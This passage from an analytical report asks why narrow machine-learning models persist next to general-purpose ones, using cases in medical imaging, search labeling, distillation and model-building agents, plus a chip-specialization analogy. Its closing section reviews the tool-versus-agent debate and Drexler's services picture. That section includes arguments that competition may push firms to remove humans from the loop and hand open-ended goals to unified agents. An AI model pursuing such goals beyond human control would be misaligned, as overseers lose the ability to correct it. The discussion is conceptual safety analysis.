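| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, matter because they include those the radiologists missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, or roughly 82 cancers compared with 93 under standard reading, with about 53,000 women in each group. The difference was not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time. The trial met its main aim, which was to show that AI support was not worse than standard reading by more than a set margin.

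The higher share found at screening needs careful interpretation. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore have been found later, perhaps at the next screening, or might never have caused symptoms. Longer follow-up would help to show which.

A trial of this size is enough because it only has to compare the system with radiologists, who miss about a quarter of cancers under the standard method, rather than demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion.

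The last women joined the trial in December 2022, but the results did not appear until January 2026. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) notes that the trial tested one version of one product, Transpara 1.7.0. The maker of a narrow model can keep that version in service or compare a new one with it on stored scans. OpenAI, by contrast, released a successor to GPT-5.6 Luna after about three months. A hospital could run the same trial on a hosted model only if the supplier agreed to keep the tested version available for years.

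### Will certification keep models narrow?

Certification slows the replacement of narrow models. The official count of generative devices is zero, and Europe's proposed aviation rules leave generative AI for later. But certified systems may not always use narrow models, because regulators have changed their methods before. According to Covington, the FDA authorized the first pre-approved change plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress and formal guidance addressed them.

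The FDA may be starting a similar process for generative AI. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it considers assessing generative AI devices somewhat as doctors are assessed, with examinations, supervised practice and periodic re-evaluation. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes testing options, including benchmarks and "shadow deployment", where a device runs on real cases without affecting care. Developers of foundation models could also give the FDA confidential files about their models for device makers to cite in their applications.

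The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, says the agency has been reluctant to do this in practice. The paper is not even draft guidance, and Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance. If developers do become responsible, suppliers of general-purpose models might become more cautious about medical uses.

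General-purpose models can also enter safety-critical fields without certification, as tools that inform or advise a person. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive says that most generative tools in medicine are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by handling administrative work. Dexcom added generative wellness advice to its glucose sensors in 2024 and said it did not need to submit the feature to the FDA first. In aviation, EASA suggests that a tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

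EASA warns that people may trust a system too much and that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The imaging company Harrison.ai makes software that drafts radiology reports for a radiologist to check and approve. The software has the FDA's breakthrough designation, a status for promising devices, but not clearance. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company announcement, cites a pilot study in which the drafts cut reporting time by 49%. In a separate internal test, the drafts contained 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. The announcement gives no figure for how often radiologists approved an error in a draft. If they save time by checking less carefully, the software has more influence over the diagnosis than its label as a drafting tool implies.

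Certified systems are weak evidence about why narrow models persist in general. If the remnant reading is right, narrow models will survive longest where regulation slows change, so finding them in aircraft and hospitals does little to support the vindication reading. Certified systems do fit Drexler's services picture, because approvers insist on bounded tasks whatever kind of model performs them. General-purpose models are most likely to gain authority where a simple monitor can check their output, or where regulators come to accept examinations and supervised practice as evidence. Gaining authority will be hardest where a system has to act within milliseconds and a single error could kill someone.

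## General models that label data, supply features and build narrow models

A company that can't run a general-purpose model in a live system because of regulation, response time or cost can still use one to build that system. The large model can label training examples, turn text or images into input columns, or write the code, while a small model still answers the requests.

### Labels from a language model

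A search engine needs examples of good and bad results to learn from. Clicks are a biased guide because people tend to click whatever is at the top, and rare queries get few clicks. Human graders are more reliable but expensive. Rokon, Desai and colleagues, in *Scaling Dense Retrieval with LLM-Annotated Training Data*, put the price at $0.10 to $0.50 per query-product pair. At that price, grading five million pairs for the hypothetical retailer would cost at least $500,000. Using GPT-6 Luna instead would cost about $275, at 500 input tokens and 10 output tokens per pair.

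Meyerzon (2026), in *Using LLMs to amplify human labeling and improve Dash search relevance*, describes how Dropbox trains the model that ranks documents in its workplace search tool:

1. People grade a small set of query-document pairs from 1 to 5.
2. A language model grades the same pairs, and engineers adjust its prompt until the two sets of grades are close enough. They measure the average squared difference, so a 5 where a person gave a 3 counts as 4, and the worst possible error counts as 16.
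3. The language model grades hundreds of thousands or even millions of other pairs offline.
4. Engineers train a ranker on those grades with methods such as XGBoost, and the ranker answers live searches.
5. People review cases where users' behavior contradicts the grades, such as clicks on a document with a low grade.

Dropbox keeps the human-graded set permanently, because a new prompt or model version can make the grades worse without anyone noticing. It also gives the language model tools for looking up company jargon such as "diet sprite", which is the name of a performance management tool at Dropbox.

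An untuned general-purpose model may be a poor grader. Walmart tested several on 100,000 pairs that trained people had graded on a five-point scale. With only a prompt, GPT-4 matched the human grades on 68.2% of pairs and Claude 3 on 70.1%. A chain of three models that Walmart fine-tuned for the task matched them on 89.1%. The smallest, with 184 million parameters, graded 74.5% of the pairs and passed the rest to language models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Apple, reports that a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 0.80 on App Store results, while an untuned one with 30 billion reached 0.38. GPT-4 and Claude 3 are old, so current models would probably do better with only a prompt.

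Walmart used its chain to label the pairs from which it built more than 240 million training examples. A 22.7-million-parameter model trained on these examples now retrieves sponsored products. In a two-week online A/B test, it raised ad spending by 2.8% over a version trained on clicks. The improvement also depended on the order of training. When Rokon and colleagues trained the model on all the examples at once instead of moving from easy to hard ones, its ranking score fell from 0.923 to 0.843, below the click-trained model's 0.878. Leaving out the two language models and using only the smallest grader lowered the ranking score by just 0.009.

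### How labeling errors carry over

About 11% of Walmart's labels disagree with human judgment. How much this matters depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. If the grader makes scattered mistakes about phone chargers, the small model still learns from mostly correct examples. If the grader always treats phone cases as good results for "iPhone charger", the small model will learn to show phone cases, and more labels will only reinforce the mistake. An overall agreement rate doesn't show whether the errors are scattered or consistent.

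The theoretical analysis in *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) supports this. A student trained only on its teacher's top choice predicts correctly under the same condition as the teacher, so this training does not remove the teacher's systematic errors. A student trained on the teacher's top two choices predicts correctly under a weaker condition, because the correct label is more often among those two than ranked first.

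A company also needs test labels from another source. If the same language model grades both the training data and the test, its systematic errors will count as correct answers. Walmart avoided this by having people grade the results for 30,303 separate queries.

### A grocery recommender with GPT-5 as teacher

*A Cascaded Generative Approach for e-Commerce Recommendations* (Hasani, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the grocery delivery company Instacart. A language model writes themes for the sections of a customer's home page, such as "Flavor builders for weeknight meals". Another step chooses keywords that retrieve products for each theme, and existing models rank the results.

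For the keyword step, Instacart fine-tuned a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on answers from GPT-5. In offline tests, 91.5% of the top five products fitted their theme with the small model, compared with 93.1% with GPT-5 and 82.4% with the old system. Instacart relied heavily on language models to judge the results, so the scores may reflect some of GPT-5's errors.

A fine-tuned DeBERTa encoder then removes sections whose products don't fit. It was trained on a commercial language model's labels, which people helped validate, and it matches the reference labels over 90% of the time. It costs over 99% less than using a language model for the same check, which let Instacart filter sections for every user in its online experiments.

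In the A/B test, the number of items added to carts per page view rose by 2.7%. However, GPT-5 wrote both the themes and the keywords, because the small keyword model was not ready for deployment. The result therefore supports combining GPT-5 with a narrow filter and narrow rankers, but provides little evidence about the small model. Instacart stored GPT-5's output in advance, so customers did not have to wait for it. Instacart started with a general-purpose model and plans to move part of its work to a smaller, specialized one, whereas under the remnant reading, work should move from narrow models to general ones.

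### Embeddings as features

A product description has to be converted into numbers, such as an embedding, before boosted trees can use it. The retailer could run each description through a frozen text model that returns 384 numbers and add each number as a column in its sales table. Meta's GEM passes information to smaller ad models in a similar way, and frozen vision backbones supply embeddings for factory inspection.

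Updating the text model can break models trained on its embeddings. Suppose the first two numbers in a product's embedding are 0.8 and 0.6, and a decision tree predicts strong summer sales for products with more than 0.7 in the first column. The new version rotates the first two columns of every embedding by 90 degrees, so the product's numbers become −0.6 and 0.8. The distances between products are unchanged, and a search that uses only new embeddings still works. But the tree now puts the product in the wrong group, and no error message appears, because the table still has 384 columns of plausible numbers.

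This can happen even if engineers retrain the same model on slightly newer data. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) explains that in a common type of recommender, rotating all the embeddings leaves the predictions unchanged, so nothing in training keeps successive versions aligned.

If 12 of the retailer's models use the embeddings, the retailer has to recompute them for all 200,000 products, retrain and test all 12 models, and keep both versions of the embeddings running until the last model has switched. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that such migrations often take months or even quarters.

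The job-matching system shortens the process by learning a matrix W that converts new embeddings into approximations of old ones:

W · e_new ≈ e_old

Existing models can then keep running. In A/B tests, they performed as well with the converted embeddings as with the originals, but they gained nothing from the better text model, so a company that wants the improvement still has to retrain them. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) similarly concludes that reusing an old search index postpones re-encoding the catalogue but does not avoid it in a complete migration.

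Engineers can instead train a new embedding model to be compatible with the old one, but only if they control its training. *Multi-modal Knowledge Preserving Adapter for Embedding Backward Compatibility* (2026) points out that this approach is therefore impossible with commercial models available only through a supplier's interface. A retailer that uses such a model may have to migrate whenever the supplier withdraws a version.

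### Training trees on a larger model's probabilities

A small model can learn from a large model's predicted probabilities, which are called soft targets. A label records only whether a borrower defaulted, while a prediction such as a 70% chance of default also shows how clear the case was.

In *Pocket Foundation Models*, Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) used tabular foundation models as teachers for boosted trees on 153 data sets. The main difficulty was that a teacher copies a row's label if that row is already in its context, giving the label a probability of over 99.9%. The resulting soft target adds almost no information to the original label.

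The solution is to take every prediction from a held-out fold:

1. Divide the training rows into five parts, or folds.
2. Give the teacher four folds as context and have it predict the labels in the fifth.
3. Repeat until the teacher has predicted every row without access to its label.
4. Train the student on these probabilities together with the true labels.

The best single teacher, TabICLv2, gave these results with an XGBoost student:

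| Model | Mean AUC | Time to predict | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2, the teacher | 0.908 | 151 ms | Data center graphics processor |
| XGBoost trained on the teacher's predictions | 0.882 | 1.9 ms | One processor core |
| CatBoost trained on ordinary labels | 0.876 | 1.2 ms | One processor core |
| XGBoost trained on ordinary labels | 0.872 | 3.8 ms | One processor core |

The student was about 80 times faster than its teacher but closed only about a fifth of the gap in AUC between CatBoost and the teacher. It beat CatBoost on 51% of the data sets, and its wins were larger than its losses. Tanna and colleagues call CatBoost "tuned" in their summary, but they used the same settings for every data set, so tuning it for each one might erase the student's 0.006 lead in AUC.

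The gain was also limited to narrow tables. The student led CatBoost by an average of 0.011 on tables with up to 21 columns, but by only 0.001 on wider ones. On a table of internet ads with 1,558 columns, the teacher scored 0.972, below CatBoost's 0.978, and the student trained to copy it scored lower still, at 0.950.

Few companies need the extra speed as much as the paper suggests. Its example is a fraud model that must respond in under 2 milliseconds, but Ant International allows its payment model 120 milliseconds. The method makes most sense for a company that has tables with few columns and no graphics processors in its live system.

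### Agents that write and train models

A general-purpose model can also build narrow models. The usual test of this ability is MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model for a data set. An AI agent receives the data and the scoring rule, writes and trains a model, and earns a medal if its result would have ranked high enough among the human entries.

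*Pro² Agent* (2026) reports that its agent won medals in 76.0% of the competitions and beat the median human score in 84.0%, with 48 hours on one graphics processor for each competition. With 24 hours, it won medals in 70.7%. An earlier agent based on GPT-5 won medals in 35.1%, but it had only 12 hours and an older chip. Agents can also learn from past projects. In *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026), a system using Claude Sonnet 4.6 won medals in 40.9% of a 22-competition subset in a single pass from scratch, and in 77.3% over several rounds in which it built reusable skills.

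Medals are a crude measure. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a competition in which an entry with an AUC of 0.99996 won no medal because 150 teams had perfect scores. Kaggle also chooses the data and the scoring rule in advance, and choosing them is often the hardest part of the work in a company.

*MLE Agents* (Li, Liang and Raj, 2026) describes agents that Meta used to improve a search ranker, the model that suggests queries when a user taps the search bar. The first version of the agents optimized a measure of click prediction that rewarded easy cases and did not reliably predict results with real users. Engineers replaced that measure with a weighted one based on earlier live experiments.

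In the second version, Claude Opus 4.8 searches the literature and Meta's code for ideas, selects about seven changes and writes the code for each. The system trains all the variants at once, along with a run that shows how much results vary by chance. It keeps a change if the error falls by more than the average difference between repeated runs. Over 31 days it tested 1,097 changes and kept 325. Because the threshold was only an average, some of the 325 probably passed by chance.

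The final model raised the number of searches by 0.23% in an A/B test, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08% to 0.38%. It also made the page appear more slowly, which the agents' objective did not take into account. The campaign used about 360,000 graphics processor hours, which would cost $720,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. That could be worthwhile for a service with over a billion requests a day, but the retailer would have to use only models that train in minutes.

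Several of the accepted changes were designs Meta's team had never tried, but the two largest gains came from adjusting training settings. *AutoRSE* (2026) similarly finds that agents improve recommenders mostly through engineering refinements, and that ideas from human experts and recent research help much more than the agents' own ideas.

Agents may help most with models that engineers neglect. Meta's ad system has dozens of ranking models, and trying one idea on one model can take an engineer days or weeks. *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that applies lessons from one model to another and can also handle maintenance, such as retraining a model on the latest data and comparing the results. General ability was not enough for this work, since a language model without Meta's tools and instructions got only 8% of questions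 about operating one ranking model right, while the agent that had them got 68%.

Companies differ in how much they let agents decide. At Meta, engineers review the agent's work after each stage. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a system in which engineers choose which models to test on live traffic and approve any full launch. YouTube's system gives agents more freedom. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one Gemini agent that proposes and trains changes and another that chooses which ones to test on users and when to stop a test. The system has produced several launches.

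Cheaper engineering could also make narrow models worthwhile at lower call volumes. In the earlier break-even example, the narrow model costs $300,000 a year and becomes cheaper than GPT-6 Luna at 8.2 million calls a day. If agents cut that yearly cost to $60,000, including the cost of the agents, the break-even point would fall to 1.6 million calls a day.

### Drexler's development layer or dependence on general models

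These agents resemble the research layer in Drexler's 2019 report. Claude wrote changes to Meta's ranker, but the ranker runs without Claude, as Drexler expected of finished services. The agents' work also consists of bounded tasks that people can review.

On the other reading, narrow models are becoming a product of general ones and therefore depend on them. How far this is true varies with what the general model supplies:

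| Supplied by the general model | If the supplier withdrew it tomorrow | When the company next updates its narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The narrow model would keep working | The company could reuse stored labels but would need another grader for new data |
| Embeddings | Known items would keep working, but new ones would have no embedding | The company would have to adopt another embedding model and retrain every model that uses it |
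| Code | The narrow model would keep working | Engineers or another agent could take over |

Embeddings therefore create the strongest dependence, though a company that runs an open-weight embedding model on its own servers avoids most of it. When a general model supplies labels or code, the narrow model depends on it mainly for further improvement. Walmart and Apple also reduced their dependence on outside suppliers by fine-tuning their own graders. But if many companies use the same commercial model to grade their data, their narrow models may share its systematic errors.

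General models depend on the companies too. Claude could not have known which measure predicts searches at Meta, because Meta learned that from its own experiments on its users.

Both readings are therefore partly right, and the development reading fits Drexler's 2023 revision better than his original report. The live rankers at Meta and YouTube are still the specialized systems he expected in 2019, but general-purpose models such as Claude and Gemini, prompted for different roles, now do most of the work of improving them.

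## The analogy with general-purpose and specialized computer chips

General-purpose and specialized computer chips have long competed. Both people who expect narrow models to last and people who expect general-purpose models to take over their tasks can cite that history.

### From single-purpose machines to general processors and back

Early computers were specialized in practice. ENIAC, from 1946, could in theory compute anything, but its operators mostly calculated artillery tables and had to rewire it by hand for a different calculation. Computers that stored their instructions in memory didn't need rewiring. But IBM still had four incompatible lines of computers in the early 1960s, each aimed at a different market, as Hennessy and Patterson (2019) recount in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*. In 1964, IBM introduced System/360, a single family for a wide range of customers.

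Microprocessors later made general-purpose computers cheap. According to O'Reilly's *The General Purpose Pendulum*, personal computers replaced word processors, which were small computers built only for typing, and eventually took over the work of CD and DVD players.

A general-purpose processor uses a lot of energy to be flexible. *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* reports that fetching and interpreting an instruction takes 10 to 4,000 times as much energy as a simple operation such as an addition. For decades customers could accept this inefficiency because a much faster general-purpose chip would soon be available.

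Progress in general-purpose chips slowed after about 2005, when smaller transistors stopped bringing the same gains in speed. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, report that performance per dollar improved by 48% a year at its peak and by 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. After ten years, a dollar would buy about 50 times as much performance at the first rate and about twice as much at the second.

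Graphics processors (GPUs) then took over large workloads, especially neural networks. A GPU runs at about a third the speed of an ordinary processor but performs roughly 100 times as many calculations in parallel. Some companies designed chips just for AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing capacity, mostly in its own chips, called TPUs.

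Specialized chips won back the largest workloads, but one of those workloads is running general-purpose language models. The history of chips therefore doesn't support a simple conclusion about whether models should be specialized or general-purpose.

### Makimoto's wave

Tsugio Makimoto, an engineer at Hitachi, noticed in 1987 that the chip industry seemed to alternate between standard products and custom ones about every ten years. A British trade magazine later named the pattern "Makimoto's wave". In *Implications of Makimoto’s Wave* (2013), he dates the swings as follows.

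| Period | Direction | Typical product |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1967 | Standard | Interchangeable transistors |
| 1967–1977 | Custom | Chips for calculators and watches |
| 1977–1987 | Standard | Microprocessors |
| 1987–1997 | Custom | Chips designed for one application |
| 1997–2007 | Standard | Chips that customers program after manufacture |
| 2007–2017 | Custom | Whole systems on a chip, such as Apple's for the iPhone |
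| 2017–2027 (forecast) | Standard | Highly flexible chips for many uses |

Makimoto attributes the swings to opposing demands from customers. Custom chips offer better performance, lower power use and a lower cost per unit. Standard chips cost less upfront, reach the market sooner and adapt more easily. Better design software pushes the industry towards custom chips until their upfront costs and delays become a burden, and then the industry returns to standard chips.

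The early decades fit this account better than the later ones. Wingard (2014), in *Makimoto's Wave Revisited for Multicore SoC Design*, thought the wave had stalled in its standard phase from the mid-1990s until about 2010. Semiconductor Engineering's *Makimoto’s Wave* reports that many people find the last few swings unconvincing, and that the field-programmable chips said to define one of them never became mainstream.

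The forecast for 2017 to 2027 also looks doubtful. In 2019, Semiconductor Engineering's *The Other Side Of Makimoto's Wave* described a "huge resurgence" of custom hardware. Standard chips still lead in AI. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia supplied most of the AI computing capacity of the big American cloud companies other than Google. But custom chips are gaining. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* gives projections that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, and that custom chip shipments will grow 44.6%, compared with 16.1% for GPUs sold on the open market.

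One difficulty with the analogy is that a standard product can still be specialized. An Nvidia GPU is standard in that anyone can buy one, but it only does certain kinds of computation well. Similarly, any company can license TabPFN, but it only makes predictions from tables.

Six decades with disputed labels are too few to establish a ten-year cycle, so Makimoto's wave can't be used to predict when narrow models will return or disappear. The opposing forces he described are a more useful part of the analogy. Coding agents that build narrow models resemble better chip-design software, and a prompt that works on the first day has the same appeal as a standard chip.

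### When a specialized chip repays its design cost

TechSpot's *Nearing peak custom ASIC adoption* calls custom silicon "an economic choice, not a technical one". Thompson and Spanuth turned that choice into a formula. A user can spend the same money on one specialized chip or on a series of general chips, each better than the last. Let *S* be the specialized chip's speed-up over today's general chip, *g* the yearly improvement of general chips, and *T* the number of years for which the price of the specialized chip would keep the user supplied with general ones. The specialized chip is the better buy when

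*S* ≥ ((1 + *g*)ᵀ − 1) ÷ (*T* × ln(1 + *g*))

The right-hand side is the average performance of the general chips over those years, relative to today's. Lower production volume increases *T*, because spreading the design cost over fewer chips makes each specialized chip more expensive, and the same money would buy general chips for longer.

Suppose designing a specialized chip costs $30 million and making each copy costs $50. A general chip costs $100, including its share of design costs, and lasts four years. If the manufacturer makes 83,000 specialized chips, each costs about $411, including $361 for design. The same money would buy about 4.1 general chips, which would last about 16.5 years if used one after another.

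If general chips improve by 48% a year, the last one in the comparison would be more than 600 times as fast as today's, and a specialized chip would need a speed-up of about 100 to be worth buying. If general chips improve by 8% a year, the same specialized chip would need a speed-up of only 2.

Few people would keep a chip for 16 years, so these thresholds should not be taken too literally. The more reliable finding is that slower progress in general-purpose chips makes specialization worthwhile for many more users. Thompson and Spanuth still expect three groups to miss out: those whose calculations gain little from a specialized chip, those with too little demand, and those who can't combine their demand with others'.

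### The same terms for models

| Term | For a chip | For a narrow model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Design | Data, engineering and maintenance |
| Volume | Chips made | Predictions per day |
| Speed-up | Faster or more efficient calculation | Cheaper, faster or more accurate predictions |
| General improvement | Yearly progress of general processors | Pace of frontier models |
| Time in use | Years before replacement | Time before drift or a better design makes the model obsolete |

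The pace of improvement in frontier models should worry anyone who builds narrow ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of at least five each year, far faster than general chips ever improved. If a narrow model costs as much as three years of calls to a general-purpose model, and its owner never upgrades it, it would need an advantage of about 26 times over today's general model at that pace. Gundlach and colleagues found a slower rate, a factor of 1.7 a year, for the lowest-scoring models on a hard science test. At that rate, an advantage of about 2.5 times would be enough.

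Narrow models should therefore survive where one owner makes an enormous number of predictions, or where improvements in general models do little to close the gap with narrow ones, for instance because the task depends on private records. They should disappear from low-volume tasks that frontier models are getting better at.

Ad ranking at Meta is an extremely high-volume task, and as the analogy predicts, the company keeps building larger narrow models for it while also developing its own language models. This is only weak evidence for the analogy, because almost every other explanation for the survival of narrow models predicts the same thing.

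Decathlon's sales forecasts are a harder case for the analogy. They take only a few cents of computing a week, so on volume alone the company should have moved to a general-purpose model. Instead, it replaced its old forecasting network with a fine-tuned version of Chronos-2, which only forecasts time series. Amazon had already paid for the pretraining and could spread that cost over many users. Thompson and Spanuth suggested a similar arrangement for chips, in which cloud companies could pay for specialized processors and rent them to customers too small to order their own.

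So the theory's prediction fits Decathlon only if volume means the total number of predictions Chronos-2 makes for all its users. That is a reasonable way to count, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a low-volume task can count as high-volume whenever someone has found a way to share the model.

### Three ways in which models differ from chips

Engineers design specialized chips using software that runs on general-purpose processors, but a new chip still costs tens of millions of dollars. A general-purpose model can sometimes build a competing specialized model for the price of a meal.

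*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (Green, Le Goues and Brown, 2026) tested this on SAT solvers, programs that determine whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Engineers use them to check circuits and software, among other things. For each of 189 families of formulas, the researchers gave a coding agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, sample formulas and asked it to write a new solver. They held out 20% of the formulas for testing.

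A solver took an hour and a half to produce and cost $37 on average. The specialized solvers matched or beat the best of four past competition winners on 64% of the families, and were about five times faster on average, including the time to check their answers. One of them recognizes formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves they have no solution because the board has too few rows. At a fivefold speed-up, a $37 solver pays for itself if the user would otherwise have spent at least about $46 on computing for that family.

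These solvers are ordinary programs, not trained models, and they suit automation unusually well because a small, trusted program can check every answer. Nobody has to trust the agent that wrote the solver. A fraud model's score has no comparable check until a chargeback arrives, and an agent can't make up for missing payment data by writing better code. Specialized solvers can also help build general ones. Green and colleagues combined more than a hundred early specialized solvers into a general-purpose solver that won the SAT track at the 2026 SAT Competition.

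Faster progress in general-purpose chips only makes specialized chips less attractive. Progress in general models has the same effect on narrow models, but it also lowers the fixed cost of building them. Which effect is larger probably depends on the task. A better language model gives a company less reason to train an invoice classifier, but at Meta it has mostly become a cheaper way to improve the ad ranker.

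Models also differ from chips in that making another copy costs almost nothing, although running it still takes hardware. This is why suppliers such as Amazon can offer one forecasting model to thousands of companies. A company can also run narrow and general-purpose models on the same accelerators and choose between them for each request, without buying a second kind of machine.

The most serious difference is in accuracy. A general chip and a specialized chip that run the same calculation should give the same answer, so they compete on speed, energy and price. Two models can give different answers, and training on broad data can make the general model's answers better. Google has given part of Google Translate's work to Gemini, even though the service handles so much text that the chip analogy would favor keeping its specialized translation model. In the formula, *S* can fall below 1 when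 it measures accuracy, and no volume of use will then recover the cost of building the specialized model.

Broad training doesn't help everywhere. Language models do poorly on business tables, for example. A company can also get the benefit of broad training by fine-tuning a general model into one that does a single job, whereas a chip designer can't turn a finished general-purpose processor into a specialized one in an hour. In Šuppa and Kopčan's tests, fine-tuning was the most accurate way to use 500 labels.

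### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which often comes up in this argument, reviews the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built their own knowledge into their programs, but simpler methods that used more computation for search and learning eventually outperformed them.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton argues against building knowledge in by hand. This doesn't imply that general-purpose models will defeat narrow ones, because a narrow model can learn everything it knows from data. His first example, the system that beat the world chess champion in 1997, used special hardware and only played chess. The essay helps explain why some narrow models outperform others. At Ant International, a large network that read raw payment histories outperformed boosted trees that relied on risk indicators engineers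 had developed over several years.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whatever its merits. Neural networks are her main example. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms decades before GPUs made large networks practical. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that the same could now happen with transformers, as chips optimized for them draw attention away from alternatives such as text diffusion, which may lack efficient hardware.

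This helps explain why companies are consolidating their narrow models now. Older ad and recommendation models left most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. Meta and Kuaishou reduced this waste by rebuilding their recommenders to work more like language models, which made much larger recommenders affordable. These systems don't need to perform a chatbot's tasks to benefit from chips designed for chatbots.

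## Whether the persistence of narrow models bears on frontier AI risk

Someone who learns how much of the economy runs on fraud scores and ad rankers might conclude that fears about advanced AI are exaggerated. Those fears mostly concern a general agent, a system that pursues goals across many domains with little supervision, and an ad ranker is nothing like that. The argument from persistence to safety goes roughly as follows:

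1. Most deployed AI is narrow.
2. What companies deploy shows what the economy demands.
3. Advanced AI will therefore arrive as bounded services.
4. The risk from a general agent is therefore smaller than people fear.

Drexler's own argument is more careful, because it rests on how AI research works. The survival of narrow models doesn't confirm that argument, though it can easily seem to.

### Deployment and demand

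Most deployed AI is probably narrow when measured by number of models and predictions, though it may not be when measured by spending. A narrow system can still be highly autonomous, like a trading program that buys and sells shares without human approval. Gwern mentions in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that YouTube's recommender moved from predicting the next video to a form of reinforcement learning, which made it more like an agent without broadening its task.

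Inferring demand from deployment is riskier, because companies can deploy only what exists at a price they can afford. In 2019, no coding agent worked well enough for companies to use. By 2026, Meta and YouTube were using coding agents to improve their recommenders.

The dispute about demand is older than Drexler's report. *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* traces it to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky argued that people should expect advanced AI to be a tool. His example was Google Maps, which shows a good route and leaves the decision to the user. Gwern replies that users want results, and that someone who asks for directions wants to get there, preferably without driving.

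People who approve each step also limit a system's speed. If human checks take up a share *h* of the total time, even infinitely fast software can make the process at most 1 ÷ *h* times as fast. A trading firm whose staff account for half the delay in each decision can at best double its speed, while a competitor without such checks can go much faster. In chess contests that allowed computer help, strong players at first chose most of the moves themselves. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

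Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, since a system that chooses its own data, experiments and tools can learn more efficiently. At worst, an agent could simply answer questions and match the tool. This argument leaves out how long each answer takes. An agent that searched the web before scoring a payment would miss Ant International's 250-millisecond limit, so a fixed function is still the better choice there. The argument applies better to development, where Meta's agents learned from their own experiments while the search ranker they were improving remained a fixed function between updates.

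### The incentive to build agents

Drexler argued in 2019 that curiosity would lead people to build general agents, but that military and economic competition did not in itself require such agents, because buyers care about a service's scope, quality and cost. He had also told an audience in 2018 that decision makers don't want to give up their power. He expected high-level planning systems to offer them options with different trade-offs and let them choose.

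His argument depends partly on his definition. Comprehensive services include coordinating all the other services, so by definition no agent could do more. The real disagreement is over whether a collection of bounded systems could do the same work as well and as cheaply as a single agent.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report, agreed that services would come first because structured approaches tend to need less computing power. But in vision and language, systems trained end to end had beaten systems assembled from parts. He therefore expected a single general agent to outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one.

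In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also thought some tasks are hard to divide among services. His example was writing the comments themselves, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how separate services would do this together.

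Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the loop. If a chief executive can't improve on one system's advice or another's execution, the company has no reason to keep her. Someone might then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

In *Book Review*, Scott Alexander found much of the services picture common sense. But he thought that if services were less effective than an agent, people would eventually feel pressure to build the agent, and he wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. He also wondered about tasks that have few precedents and seem to need general common sense, such as planning a defense against a nuclear attack. Drexler answered that a system with such knowledge could still provide a service. Alexander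 reached no firm conclusion.

Recommenders support Shah's reasoning, though they haven't reached the end point he expected. Yandex's single network did better than the cascade it replaced, but it still only recommends music. End-to-end training favors merging the parts of one task. Whether it also favors merging separate tasks probably depends on how much they have in common, and language tasks have a lot in common.

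In the discussion below Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why people wouldn't assemble an agent from services as soon as they could. Drexler's report relies on a period in which defenders use very capable services to prepare for dangerous agents, and Dai saw no good reason to expect such a period. Shah answered in part that the methods of the time produced systems that optimize over limited time spans. This answer is weaker now that Meta's agents have spent 31 days improving one ranker, although engineers chose the measure the agents worked towards.

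Drexler has put less weight on specialized models since his 2023 update. In *AI Prospects*, he introduced a 2025 essay with the line "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". He still sees a place for small models. *How and why to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his work, mentions coordinated small models that outcompete large ones on narrow tasks.

In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler looks for safety in how people organize AI systems' work. Competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from AI, other systems carry out bounded tasks with fixed budgets, and monitors report problems. He accepts that people may build unified agents, but argues that high capability doesn't require them and that dangerous drives depend on design choices.

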